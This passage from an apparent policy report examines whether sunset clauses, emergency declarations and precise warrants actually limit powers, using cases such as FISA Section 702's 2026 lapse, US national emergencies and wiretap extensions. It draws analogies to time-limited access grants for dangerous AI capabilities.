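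Laws with end dates differ from other laws from the start, which is a problem for all of this research. Legislators put end dates on laws that divide them, on responses to problems they expect to be temporary, and on laws that would otherwise look too expensive, such as the 2017 tax cuts. Underhill and Ayres report that the 2017 law was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost $2.2 trillion without its end dates. Critics at the time predicted that Congress would extend the personal income tax cuts before they expired in December 2025. In July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

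Counting renewals would therefore mix laws that legislators expected to end with laws they never meant to end. A fair test would attach end dates to laws at random, which no legislature is likely to agree to. Individual cases can at least show what happened when a deadline arrived and who wanted the law to continue.

### Section 702: eighteen years of renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. It had three layers of permission. Congress authorized it for a few years at a time. A court that mostly works in secret approved the agencies' procedures for up to a year. The government could then direct companies to hand over messages, without a separate court order for each target.

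The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect the messages that targets send to Americans, and the FBI can later search the collection for a particular American's messages without a warrant. Critics in both parties have tried to change this at each renewal.

| Congress acted | New end date | What it did |
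|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Passed the law |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Renewed it unchanged |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Renewed it with limited changes, after a short stopgap |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | Attached a stopgap to the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | Renewed it with new rules for FBI searches |
| April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Passed a ten-day extension, then a longer one |

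The end dates did force some decisions. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law and renewed Section 702 for only two years, less than in any earlier full renewal. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its rules before the 2024 renewal, so the new law probably explains only part of the fall. But the bureau also knew that it would soon have to defend its record to Congress.

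The terms got shorter as the opposition grew. In 2012 Congress renewed the law unchanged for five years. Guariglia (2026) reports in *Keep Pushing* that by 17 April 2026 Congress could pass only a ten-day renewal, after a late-night standoff in which a bipartisan group held out for a warrant requirement. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that was campaigning for that requirement.

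### How Section 702 lapsed

In early June 2026 Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension of Section 702, with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was known for using his post as a housing regulator to attack the president's perceived enemies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's pick. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, warned against a "weaponized" intelligence director.

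Both chambers tried to pass an extension that week, but the efforts failed "in bipartisan fashion", according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the permanent post but said that Pulte would still serve for a short time. Members of Congress left town the same day, and the law lapsed at the end of Friday. It was the first time Section 702 had expired, according to DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

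Many of the members who blocked renewal wanted the surveillance programme to continue, either with a warrant requirement or under a different director. They could not have repealed a permanent law over Pulte's appointment, since Trump would have vetoed the repeal. Because this law had an end date, they only had to withhold their votes. The burden therefore shifted much as Gersen describes, but the dispute over Pulte decided the result, rather than a review finding that the country no longer needed the surveillance.

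### Why the surveillance continued

The agencies kept collecting messages after 12 June because the law had a transition clause. Under that clause, any order, authorization or directive issued under the law "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that order. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the special court reportedly approved the programme for one year. The court's order is secret, but the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027.

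Section 702 will thus have stayed in use for 278 days after Congress let it lapse. The length of the delay depends on when the court last approved the programme. If it had done so the day before the law ended, the agencies could have continued until June 2027. If its last approval had been in July 2025, they would have had to stop within about a month.

Phone and internet companies have little room to refuse to cooperate after the law expires, though some lawmakers worried that they would. The transition clause keeps both their duties and their legal protection in force, and a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. There is also a precedent in the Protect America Act of 2007, the temporary law that Section 702 replaced, which expired in early 2008 with a similar transition clause. When a company resisted a directive issued under the expired law, the court ruled that the directive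 was still valid and that the court could still enforce it.

People on both sides of the surveillance debate thought the immediate danger was small. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought Congress would be irresponsible to take any avoidable risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants tighter privacy rules, also expected the risks to be limited. The transition clause probably made it easier for Congress to let the law lapse, since no intelligence would be lost that weekend.

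The harder deadline is in March. Unless Congress acts, the government will then generally need a court order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a major change for a programme with about 350,000 targets.

Officials might look for a way around the lapse. Six days before it, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies identify what they would lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. A president can already authorise some surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but only in narrow cases, such as monitoring communications channels used only by foreign powers.

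### The attempt to bring it back

Supporters of Section 702 have spent the autumn trying to revive it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and many of them want a warrant requirement. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He therefore wants to renew it in the last weeks of the old Congress.

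Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. This would largely undo the effect of the end date. Members who oppose warrantless searches could no longer defeat the renewal by withholding their votes. They would have to remove it from the defence bill or vote against the whole bill, including soldiers' pay. Congress passed a renewal this way in December 2023.

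On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought the programme for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

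No renewal had been reported as of 4 December 2026. If one passes before 17 March, the first lapse in the law's history will have caused no gap in the agencies' collection.

### Two laws that ended

The federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in September 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. The National Rifle Association, the main gun-owners' lobby, had campaigned against renewal in an election year. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby wanted that bill but was willing to lose it to stop the renewal, and senators rejected the whole package 90 to 8.

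The ban's lapse in 2004 is weak evidence that permissions to use AI will lapse too. The ban had forbidden people to make or sell certain new guns, so its end let them do so again and left almost nothing to wind down. When an AI grant ends, its users lose something. Those users are likely to be the best-organised group around an access programme, while the best-organised group in 2004 wanted the ban to end.

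Section 215 of the Patriot Act is a closer comparison because it gave officials a power they wanted to keep. Congress passed the act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the government obtain business records for terrorism and espionage investigations with an order from the same special court that oversees Section 702. It was first set to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, renewed most of the act's expiring powers in March 2006, and later renewed Section 215 several more times.

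In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had used Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Two years later, Congress let the provision lapse for about a day, then revived it with a ban on such bulk collection. In 2019 the agency ended the narrower programme that had replaced bulk collection, after technical problems had led the agency to collect records it had no right to.

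By the time Section 215 came up for renewal again in March 2020, officials had abandoned its most controversial use. The House passed a renewal on 11 March, but the Senate did not pass it before the 15 March deadline. In May the Senate approved an amended version. A proposal to require a warrant for people's web browsing history fell one vote short. Trump then threatened to veto the bill, it lost much of its support in the House, and Congress never revived the provision.

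Section 215 also had a transition clause, which was looser than Section 702's. It set no final date and let officials keep using the power in any investigation that had begun before the lapse, or for any offence that had begun or occurred before it. An investigation of a foreign spy network opened in 2019 could therefore still rely on Section 215 years later. For new investigations, officials went back to an older, narrower law that covers the records of businesses such as hotels and car rental firms.

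### When does a deadline lead to a lapse?

| Deadline | Main opposition | How supporters tried to renew | What continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702, December 2023 | Privacy advocates in both parties | In the annual defence bill, which passed | The whole programme |
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | Gun owners' lobby | In a bill on lawsuits against gun makers, which failed | Almost nothing |
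| Section 215, 2020 | Privacy advocates in both parties, then the president | In a separate bill, which failed | Use in earlier investigations |
| Section 702, June 2026 | Privacy advocates, then Democrats opposed to Pulte | In separate extensions, which failed | The whole programme, until March 2027 |

There was organised opposition every time, including when Section 702 survived. Opposition may be necessary for a contested law to lapse, but it isn't enough. In December 2023, unlike the other times, supporters could put the renewal in a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. Four deadlines are too few to prove a rule, and these were unusually prominent, whereas laws that lapse because nobody needs them any more rarely make the news.

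The American Civil Liberties Union and a group of senators worked against Section 702 for years, but an AI access grant would usually face no opposition. If the hospital asks for another 30 days, the people who might object are its suppliers and patients, and they probably don't know the grant exists. The hospital wants to continue, and the developer earns money if it does. A lapse would then depend on a reviewer, with no one else arguing for the grant to end.

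Review seems to have mattered less than opposition in these cases, although it gave opponents evidence to use. The FBI has to publish how often it searches for Americans' data, and the court's opinions usually become public after some months, with parts blacked out, so reformers could point to specific abuses. But the hiring credit survived despite good evidence that it did little. The assault weapons ban lapsed after researchers funded by the Justice Department predicted in 2004 that renewing it would have small effects at best. The gun lobby had opposed the ban from the beginning, though, and would presumably have fought it whatever the researchers found.

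Quandt advises state legislators to make the threat of expiry credible by requiring a vote for each renewal and ruling out automatic extensions. The history of Section 702 supports this, since members of Congress won new limits on the FBI only when they could plausibly let the law lapse. It also shows how easily a legislature can evade such a rule by putting the renewal in a defence bill of a thousand or more pages. The renewal then gets a vote, but hardly anyone decides how to vote on the bill because of it.

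An election can also stop a law from being renewed. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, ran only until 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term. Adams's opponents won the election of 1800, and the act expired on schedule. Himes and Rounds are in a hurry for a similar reason. People who have used a power for years are more likely to lose it when someone new decides on the renewal. In an AI company, the same account manager may handle every renewal, so the decision may never pass to someone new.

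### How long can a transition clause keep a power alive?

Whether the powers in a law end on its expiry date depends on the wording. Section 702's clause lets each order run to its own end date, and no order can last more than a year, so all activity under those orders must stop within a year of the lapse. Section 215's clause depends on when an investigation began, and an investigation can stay open indefinitely.

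The law on independent counsels expired, but its transition clause let each counsel continue with pending matters until that counsel decided they were complete. Congress created these prosecutors in 1978 to investigate senior officials, and gave the law a five-year term. It renewed the law several times, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994, and let it end for good in 1999. David Barrett, who had been investigating a former housing secretary since 1995, published a final report in January 2006, six and a half years after the law ended.

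Without a transition clause, a lapse could end surveillance of a terrorist suspect or stop the hospital's engineers halfway through repairing a flaw. A clause can prevent this and still set a final date. For example, if a developer closed its access programme but let existing 30-day grants run out, all of them would end within 30 days.

A clause like Section 702's works only if every permission under it has its own end date. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no end dates for their cybersecurity approvals. If either company closed its programme but let existing approvals run until they expired, a customer approved in 2026 could keep access until someone revoked it.

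## Do emergency powers end when the emergency does?

Many emergency powers end when the emergency does, some within weeks, but governments have kept others for decades. A state of emergency is a formal declaration that temporarily gives a government extra powers and usually lets it suspend some rights. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, counts at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. At least 125 governments declared one during the Covid-19 pandemic.

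About 90% of constitutions have rules for emergencies, but far fewer limit how long one can last. In the Roman Republic, emergency powers expired after six months. In 1979, just under 19% of the constitutions in one survey set a time limit and required the legislature to approve extensions. By 2017, the share had risen to only 35.9%.

### What have researchers measured?

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali compiled 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke the constitution's rules during it, or continued it past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters.

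Among emergencies that responded to domestic events, unlawful ones were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. More surprisingly, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergencies where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve the declaration. One possible reason is that each extra requirement is another rule that a government might break in a hurry.

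The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. What predicts abuse in one kind of crisis may therefore not predict it in another.

These figures don't measure how long emergencies last. The 115 could include a government that overran its limit by a week, but would not include one that lawfully renewed an emergency for 70 years.

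Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, studied how quickly countries returned to their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very quickly. Others took a long time and may never have fully returned in practice. The return was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that emergency powers usually become permanent, because the sample includes short, forgotten emergencies. But the study tracks rights and institutions, so it doesn't show how many emergencies ended on the date originally set.

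Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy normally had a 5% chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to about 8%. Emergencies may not cause all of this added risk, since a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare one.

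Case studies tend to give a darker picture, partly because of how researchers choose the cases. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which the institute chose because their democracies had declined. From 2015 Hungary's government went from one emergency to the next, over migration, Covid-19 and then the war in Ukraine, and often used the powers for unrelated purposes. Turkey's emergency after the failed coup of 2016 ended in 2018, but by then a new constitution let the president govern by decree. The institute notes that many democracies come through emergencies without breaking down. Because all five democracies in the study had declined, it can illustrate how emergency powers do lasting damage but can't measure how often they do.

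### How does a US national emergency end?

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Little recounts for History.com. President Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 over a banking crisis. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

The National Emergencies Act requires presidents to give public notice of an emergency, ends the emergency after a year by default, and gives Congress a way to overturn it, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The president's emergency powers come from many other laws, above all a 1977 law that lets the president freeze foreigners' assets and block trade.

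A president can keep an emergency from ending automatically on its anniversary by publishing a renewal notice and sending it to Congress in the preceding 90 days, and nobody has to approve the renewal.

The 1976 act was meant to let Congress check the president, so it allowed a simple majority in both chambers to end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that the Constitution requires Congress to send its binding decisions to the president to sign or veto. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply. A president who wants to keep an emergency can now veto the resolution that would end it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

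In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall. Lührmann and Rooney, in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, warned that the declaration put the United States in the company of eroding democracies, although its democracy was much more robust than Turkey's. Congress voted twice that year to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and neither override succeeded. It stayed in force until President Biden ended it on his first day in office in 2021. Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

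### How many US emergencies have ended?

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the 89 declarations from November 1979 to July 2025, with the start date of each emergency and the end date of any that has ended. Because it includes forgotten emergencies, it is a fairer sample than any set of famous cases.

| Declared in | Emergencies | No end recorded by June 2026 |
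|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1 | 1 |
| 1980s | 7 | 0 |
| 1990s | 20 | 5 |
| 2000s | 17 | 9 |
| 2010s | 18 | 15 |
| 2020 to July 2025 | 26 | 21 |

The list records no end for 51 of the 89 emergencies. Six of those are more than a year old and show no renewal notice, so they may have lapsed. Presidents may also have declared others since July 2025. The number in force is therefore probably close to 50.

Of the 28 emergencies that US presidents declared before 2000, all but six have ended. Most US emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions, and presidents often ended them once the dispute behind the sanctions was over. They ended the emergencies over Nicaragua and Panama in 1990 and the one over South Africa in 1991.

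Presidents or Congress ended 33 of the emergencies by an explicit decision. Congress ended only one of these, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, with President Biden's signature. Only five emergencies lapsed because nobody renewed them, including the one over the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

Although few emergencies expired, the yearly deadline seems to have mattered. Ten of the 33 decisions came on the anniversary of the declaration or in the week before it. If the timing were random, we would expect fewer than one. President Biden ended the 21-year-old emergency over Zimbabwe two days before it came up for renewal, and the one over Burundi four days before. This supports Hamilton's argument that an end date makes someone reconsider, even when that person holds the power.

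Some of these endings changed little. At least four of the 33 emergencies ended with an order that also declared a new emergency on the same subject. In other cases, a president ended the measures but kept the emergency. President Obama did this in 2014, when he terminated the main provisions of a 2003 order on Iraq. President Trump renewed that emergency in May 2026.

Presidents have also used emergencies to get around the expiry of ordinary laws. Six of the 89 emergencies are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". When Congress let the law behind those regulations expire, presidents declared an emergency to keep the rules in force. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but in August 2025 Trump renewed the latest of these emergencies, which dates from 2001.

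### The oldest emergency

President Carter declared the Iran emergency on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran. It has lasted 47 years. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year on 3 November. The stated reasons are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the embassy hostages. Presidents of both parties have given almost the same reasons for years.

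This power still has a cause. The United States was blockading Iran in November 2026, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade, enduring electricity cuts* (2026). But the renewal notice doesn't mention the blockade, and its reasons would have applied equally in a quiet year. Normal relations are also a much harder condition to meet than the release of the hostages, which ended the original crisis after 444 days. Similarly, a hospital could get permission to use a dangerous AI capability to repair one flaw, then renew it for years because its network was "not yet secure".

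President Clinton declared a separate Iran emergency in 1995. The Brennan Center notes that it technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because the previous renewal had come early and the next one came late. Trump renewed it anyway. A legal end date depends on someone noticing that it has passed and being willing to enforce it, whereas a server would have rejected an expired credential on the first day.

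### Two routes to permanence

In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson argues that constitutions contain much more about how emergencies start than how they end. Israel and France show two ways a temporary power can become permanent.

Israel has been in a state of emergency since its founding in 1948. The Knesset, its parliament, can extend the emergency for up to a year at a time and has always done so. One justification is that the country has been constantly at war. Another is that some laws and orders are valid only during an emergency, so ending it would cancel them. The government has also used emergency mechanisms for matters unrelated to national security, which gives more people a reason to want renewal. Israel's Supreme Court has limited how the government may use the powers but has not ended the emergency.

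An AI access programme could develop the same problem. If the hospital's insurance, supplier contracts and access to other tools all required a current grant, a reviewer who refused to renew the grant would end all of these along with the hospital's use of the model.

In France, President Hollande declared an emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. It was to last 12 days, but Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Just before it ended, Parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law, so officials could still restrict suspects' movements, close places of worship and set up security perimeters without a court order.

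The new law was milder than the emergency powers in some respects. For example, police needed a judge's approval before searching a home, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. Parliament also set the main new powers to expire on 31 December 2020, but it then extended them for seven months and made them permanent in July 2021.

The French emergency would appear as finished in any list of declarations, although some of its powers are still in use. Checking whether an emergency has ended therefore requires following each power separately. The same applies to AI programmes such as Glasswing, whose partners Anthropic moved into a standing access tier.

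Johnson offers Germany as a partial counterexample. Its constitution has four kinds of emergency, each with its own conditions, and parliament can end them. But Germany has never declared the most serious kind, a state of defence, so its rules for ending one are untested. Verfassungsblog finds no strong indication that such safeguards limit abuse. By the early months of the pandemic, Mexico, which has strong safeguards, had declared an emergency only once, in 1942, while other countries with safeguards had lived under near-permanent emergencies.

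### What happened to Covid-19 powers?

In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, which gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit. Ministers ended many of them early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. The government kept a few for up to six more months, including rules that let courts hold hearings by video. Parliament replaced those rules with permanent ones.

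Ministers, however, ordered England's lockdowns under a different law, a public health act from 1984 that has no end date. They lifted the last domestic restrictions in February 2022 but kept the power to impose new ones. Ministers could already order a lockdown before the pandemic, though few people had realised it.

Other countries ended their emergencies too. Spain's last national state of alarm ended in May 2021 and Italy's emergency in March 2022. France let its special health emergency regime expire in the summer of 2022, only a year after making its anti-terrorism powers permanent.

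Houlihan and Underwood (2021) warned in *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* that the need to manage the virus long term could lead to permanent emergencies, and they named the Philippines as a possible example. President Marcos lifted the public health emergency there in July 2023, more than three years after it began.

Houlihan and Underwood also note that a government may still hold special powers after an emergency formally ends. Angola's president declared an emergency in March 2020, extended it three times and ended it in May. The government then declared a "state of calamity", which gave it a different set of powers. In some countries, the law does not make clear whether emergency decrees lapse when the emergency does. Observers suggest that Sri Lanka's government avoided declaring a formal emergency partly because it would have had to recall parliament. Strict rules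 for ending emergencies can thus encourage governments to use powers that those rules don't cover.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 125 or more governments ended their pandemic emergencies on the first date they set. Many extended them at least once. The cases above show that large, intrusive powers can end, but not what share did.

### Why do some powers outlast the emergency?

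The best-known explanation comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that crises have a ratchet effect on government, which grows easily during a crisis but shrinks only part of the way back afterwards. Officials build agencies, businesses adapt to the new rules and the public gets used to a larger state, and these changes remain after the danger has passed.

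The ratchet fits France well, since the 2017 law was milder than the emergency powers but harsher than the law before the emergency. It also fits Britain's video hearings, but it fits the lockdowns badly, because governments gave up the most intrusive restrictions almost completely. Higgs's theory allows for a large retreat, so the lockdowns don't refute it, but they show that it can't predict which powers will stay.

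*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* suggests a partial answer. It considers three ways terrorism could damage a democracy and tentatively concludes that emergency powers are not the most likely one. It gives more weight to the growth of the state's security apparatus and the effect on democratic politics. An agency with staff, a budget and databases is much harder to close than an emergency declaration is to cancel. On this view, a government that wants a power to stay temporary should avoid creating a permanent office to run it.

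Emergencies may also persist because the official who decides on renewal benefits from the power. This seems to describe US presidents, who renew their own emergencies and can veto attempts to end them. But presidents have also ended 32 emergencies, often ones that a predecessor had declared. In Israel and France, parliament approved the renewals that kept the emergencies in force.

Whether emergency powers end seems to depend on whether the reviewer is willing to oppose the person who wants them. In Israel and France, the government usually has a majority in parliament. In South Korea, the opposition had the majority in December 2024, when President Yoon declared martial law. Members of the National Assembly got into the building despite the soldiers sent to stop them and voted to lift martial law, and Yoon complied about six hours after declaring it. The Israel Democracy Institute also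 credits mass protests, parliamentary staff and hesitation among the security forces. At an AI company, a second reviewer who answers to the sales department would probably act more like the French parliament than the South Korean one.

Fear of blame also helps to explain why officials renew emergency powers. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Hollande extended the emergency within hours. It had not prevented the attack, but a president who let it lapse that month would have been blamed for the next attack.

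Ministers faced the same fear during the pandemic, since lifting restrictions could lead to deaths, but they lifted them anyway. The difference may be that ministers were also blamed for keeping the restrictions. Lockdowns burdened nearly every voter, and many complained. Officials risk little by keeping powers that burden few voters. France's anti-terrorism measures fell on a small number of people and disproportionately on Muslims, as Johnson points out, while US sanctions fall mostly on foreigners, who cannot vote.

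The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit this explanation. They hurt a large company and its customers, and the government lifted them after 18 days. Access grants are the opposite case, because the people they endanger probably don't know about them.

Emergency powers are also more likely to end when everyone can see that the emergency is over. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction contracts in the damaged area and restored them within two months. When Covid-19 deaths fell and vaccines arrived, ministers could point to a change. Terrorism has no comparable end, because a year without attacks could mean either that the danger has passed or that the powers are working.

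The same ambiguity affects permission to use dangerous AI capabilities. If the hospital gets access to repair 40 known flaws, a reviewer can check whether any remain. If it gets access to defend itself against hackers, both a quiet month and a bad one will look like reasons to renew.

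## Does requiring a precise warrant keep searches narrow?

A precise warrant limits what officers may lawfully search, and wiretap rules also seem to limit how long officers listen. But judges approve almost every application, often within minutes, and a search of a computer or a location database can expose far more than evidence of the crime under investigation.

A warrant must describe precisely the place officers will search and the things they may take, a requirement lawyers call particularity. The rule grew out of disputes in the 1760s over warrants that described neither precisely.

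### From general warrants to Marron

In April 1763 the British government wanted to punish the people behind issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a paper that had attacked a speech by the king. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant to arrest its authors, printers and publishers but named none of them. His messengers decided whom to arrest and which houses to search, and they took 49 people into custody. A warrant that leaves such choices to the officers is called a general warrant.

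Halifax had earlier signed a warrant against John Entick, who wrote for another opposition paper. It named Entick but covered all his books and papers. In November 1762 the messengers spent four hours in Entick's house, broke open locked desks and carried papers away. Entick sued them, and in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) the court ruled that no law gave a secretary of state the power to issue such a warrant.

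Customs officers in Britain's American colonies used writs of assistance, which let them search any building for smuggled goods. The writs expired six months after the death of the king. When George II died in October 1760, the officers needed new ones, and Boston merchants challenged them in court. The expiry had forced the court to decide whether to continue the writs, and it ruled against the merchants and issued new ones.

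The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, was a response to both kinds of abuse. It requires a warrant to have "probable cause", meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and to describe "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized" (text reprinted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*).

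The Supreme Court stated the aim most strictly in *Marron v. United States* (1927), writing that, as to what officers may take, "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant". In that case, Prohibition agents in San Francisco had a warrant for alcohol and equipment for making it, but they also took a ledger and some bills. The Court agreed that the warrant did not cover the ledger but still let prosecutors use it because the agents had found it while making a lawful arrest.

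### How the wiretap law answered Berger

The Fourth Amendment sets no limit on how long a search may last. This rarely matters when officers search a house, because they leave when they finish, but a hidden microphone can stay for months.

In the 1960s a New York judge let investigators hide a recorder in a lawyer's office for 60 days. What they heard led to a second 60-day order, for another man's office. After about two weeks of listening there, they uncovered a plot to bribe the head of the state's liquor authority. A jury convicted Ralph Berger of taking part, and he appealed. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the state law behind the orders. The next year, Congress passed a federal wiretap law that closely addressed the Court's objections.

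| Defect in New York's law | Federal law of 1968 |
|---|---|
| Investigators did not have to specify a particular crime or kind of conversation | The order must specify the crime, the kind of conversation and the phone or place |
| One showing of probable cause was enough for two months | An order lasts at most 30 days |
| A judge could extend an order without fresh probable cause | Each extension needs a new application and lasts at most 30 days |
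| Investigators could keep listening after they had what they came for | They must stop once they achieve the order's objective |
| They recorded everyone who entered the room | They must minimise the recording of irrelevant conversations |
| They did not have to report back to the judge or tell the target | The judge seals the recordings, and the people named in the order normally get notice within 90 days of its end |

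The Court thought a two-month order amounted to a series of searches on a single showing of probable cause. A judge would not let police search a house every day for two months on only the evidence they had on the first day.

The federal extension rule makes it harder to renew a warrant out of habit. In New York, a judge only had to find that an extension was in the public interest, so investigators could rely on reasons that were two months old. Federal investigators have to show probable cause again. They must also report what they have heard so far, or explain why they have heard nothing useful.

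The federal law also starts the 30-day period on the first day of listening or ten days after the order, whichever comes first, so investigators who wait longer than ten days lose some of it.

Minimisation restricts agents less than the word suggests. In *Scott v. United States* (1978), agents recorded almost every call on a phone for a month, though only about 40% concerned drugs, and made no real effort to avoid the rest. The Supreme Court upheld the wiretap because it found the recording reasonable in the circumstances, whatever the agents had intended.

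### How long do wiretaps last?

Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions in the cases covered by U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Original orders and extensions both averaged 30 days, so investigators evidently ask for the full period routinely. Installed wiretaps ran for 47 days on average.

These figures give a rough renewal rate:

extensions per order = 1,242 ÷ 1,735 ≈ 0.72

If every wiretap has the same chance r of an extension at each deadline, the average number of extensions is r ÷ (1 − r), which makes r about 42%. The formula used earlier for expiring laws gives an expected life of 30 ÷ (1 − 0.42), or about 52 days, close to the 47 days recorded. The match is approximate because police may not have installed every authorised wiretap and prosecutors had not reported on 329 of them.

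A typical wiretap ends within two months, and the typical length has changed little over time. The average was 43 days in 2005, according to the *Wiretap Report 2005*.

Judges rarely refuse applications, so refusals can't explain this. In 2005 judges refused one application, and the courts counted 1,773 authorised wiretaps. In 2015 they refused none of 4,148, The Washington Times (2016) reported. The text of the 2025 report does not mention refusals.

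The cost and effort of continuing are a more likely explanation. The average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, because officers have to sit and listen. Each extension needs a new application, and a senior Justice Department official must approve every federal application before a judge sees it. Weak requests may never reach a judge, which would also help explain why judges refuse so few. Many investigations also end with arrests. Leaving an AI grant in place takes almost no money or effort, so a 30-day limit might shorten access much less.

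Some wiretaps still last nearly a year, even though a judge must approve each extension. A wiretap in a federal drug investigation in California was extended ten times and ran for 330 days, and one in Queens, New York, ran for 327.

Most wiretap orders no longer limit place. In 2025, 94% of authorised wiretaps specified no location, usually because the target used a mobile phone. These orders specify the phone instead, much as an AI developer ties permission to an account rather than a building.

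### Do judges read the applications?

The best evidence on ordinary search warrants comes from Utah, where officers apply electronically and the system records when a judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyses 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, reviewed by nearly 120 judges.

Judges approved 93% of the applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. After allowing for the length and complexity of the documents, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the applications they approved. In a random sample of approved warrants, they also found some that were unconstitutionally vague and some with important errors that the judge had missed.

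Quick review of warrants was already a problem before electronic systems. In a 1985 study, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, because many warrants are simple, such as those for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, and officers learn what judges will accept. De Figueiredo and colleagues checked whether simple cases or repeated standard text could explain the speed, and their result held. Utah's courts responded that the study contained some inaccuracies, KSL NewsRadio reported.

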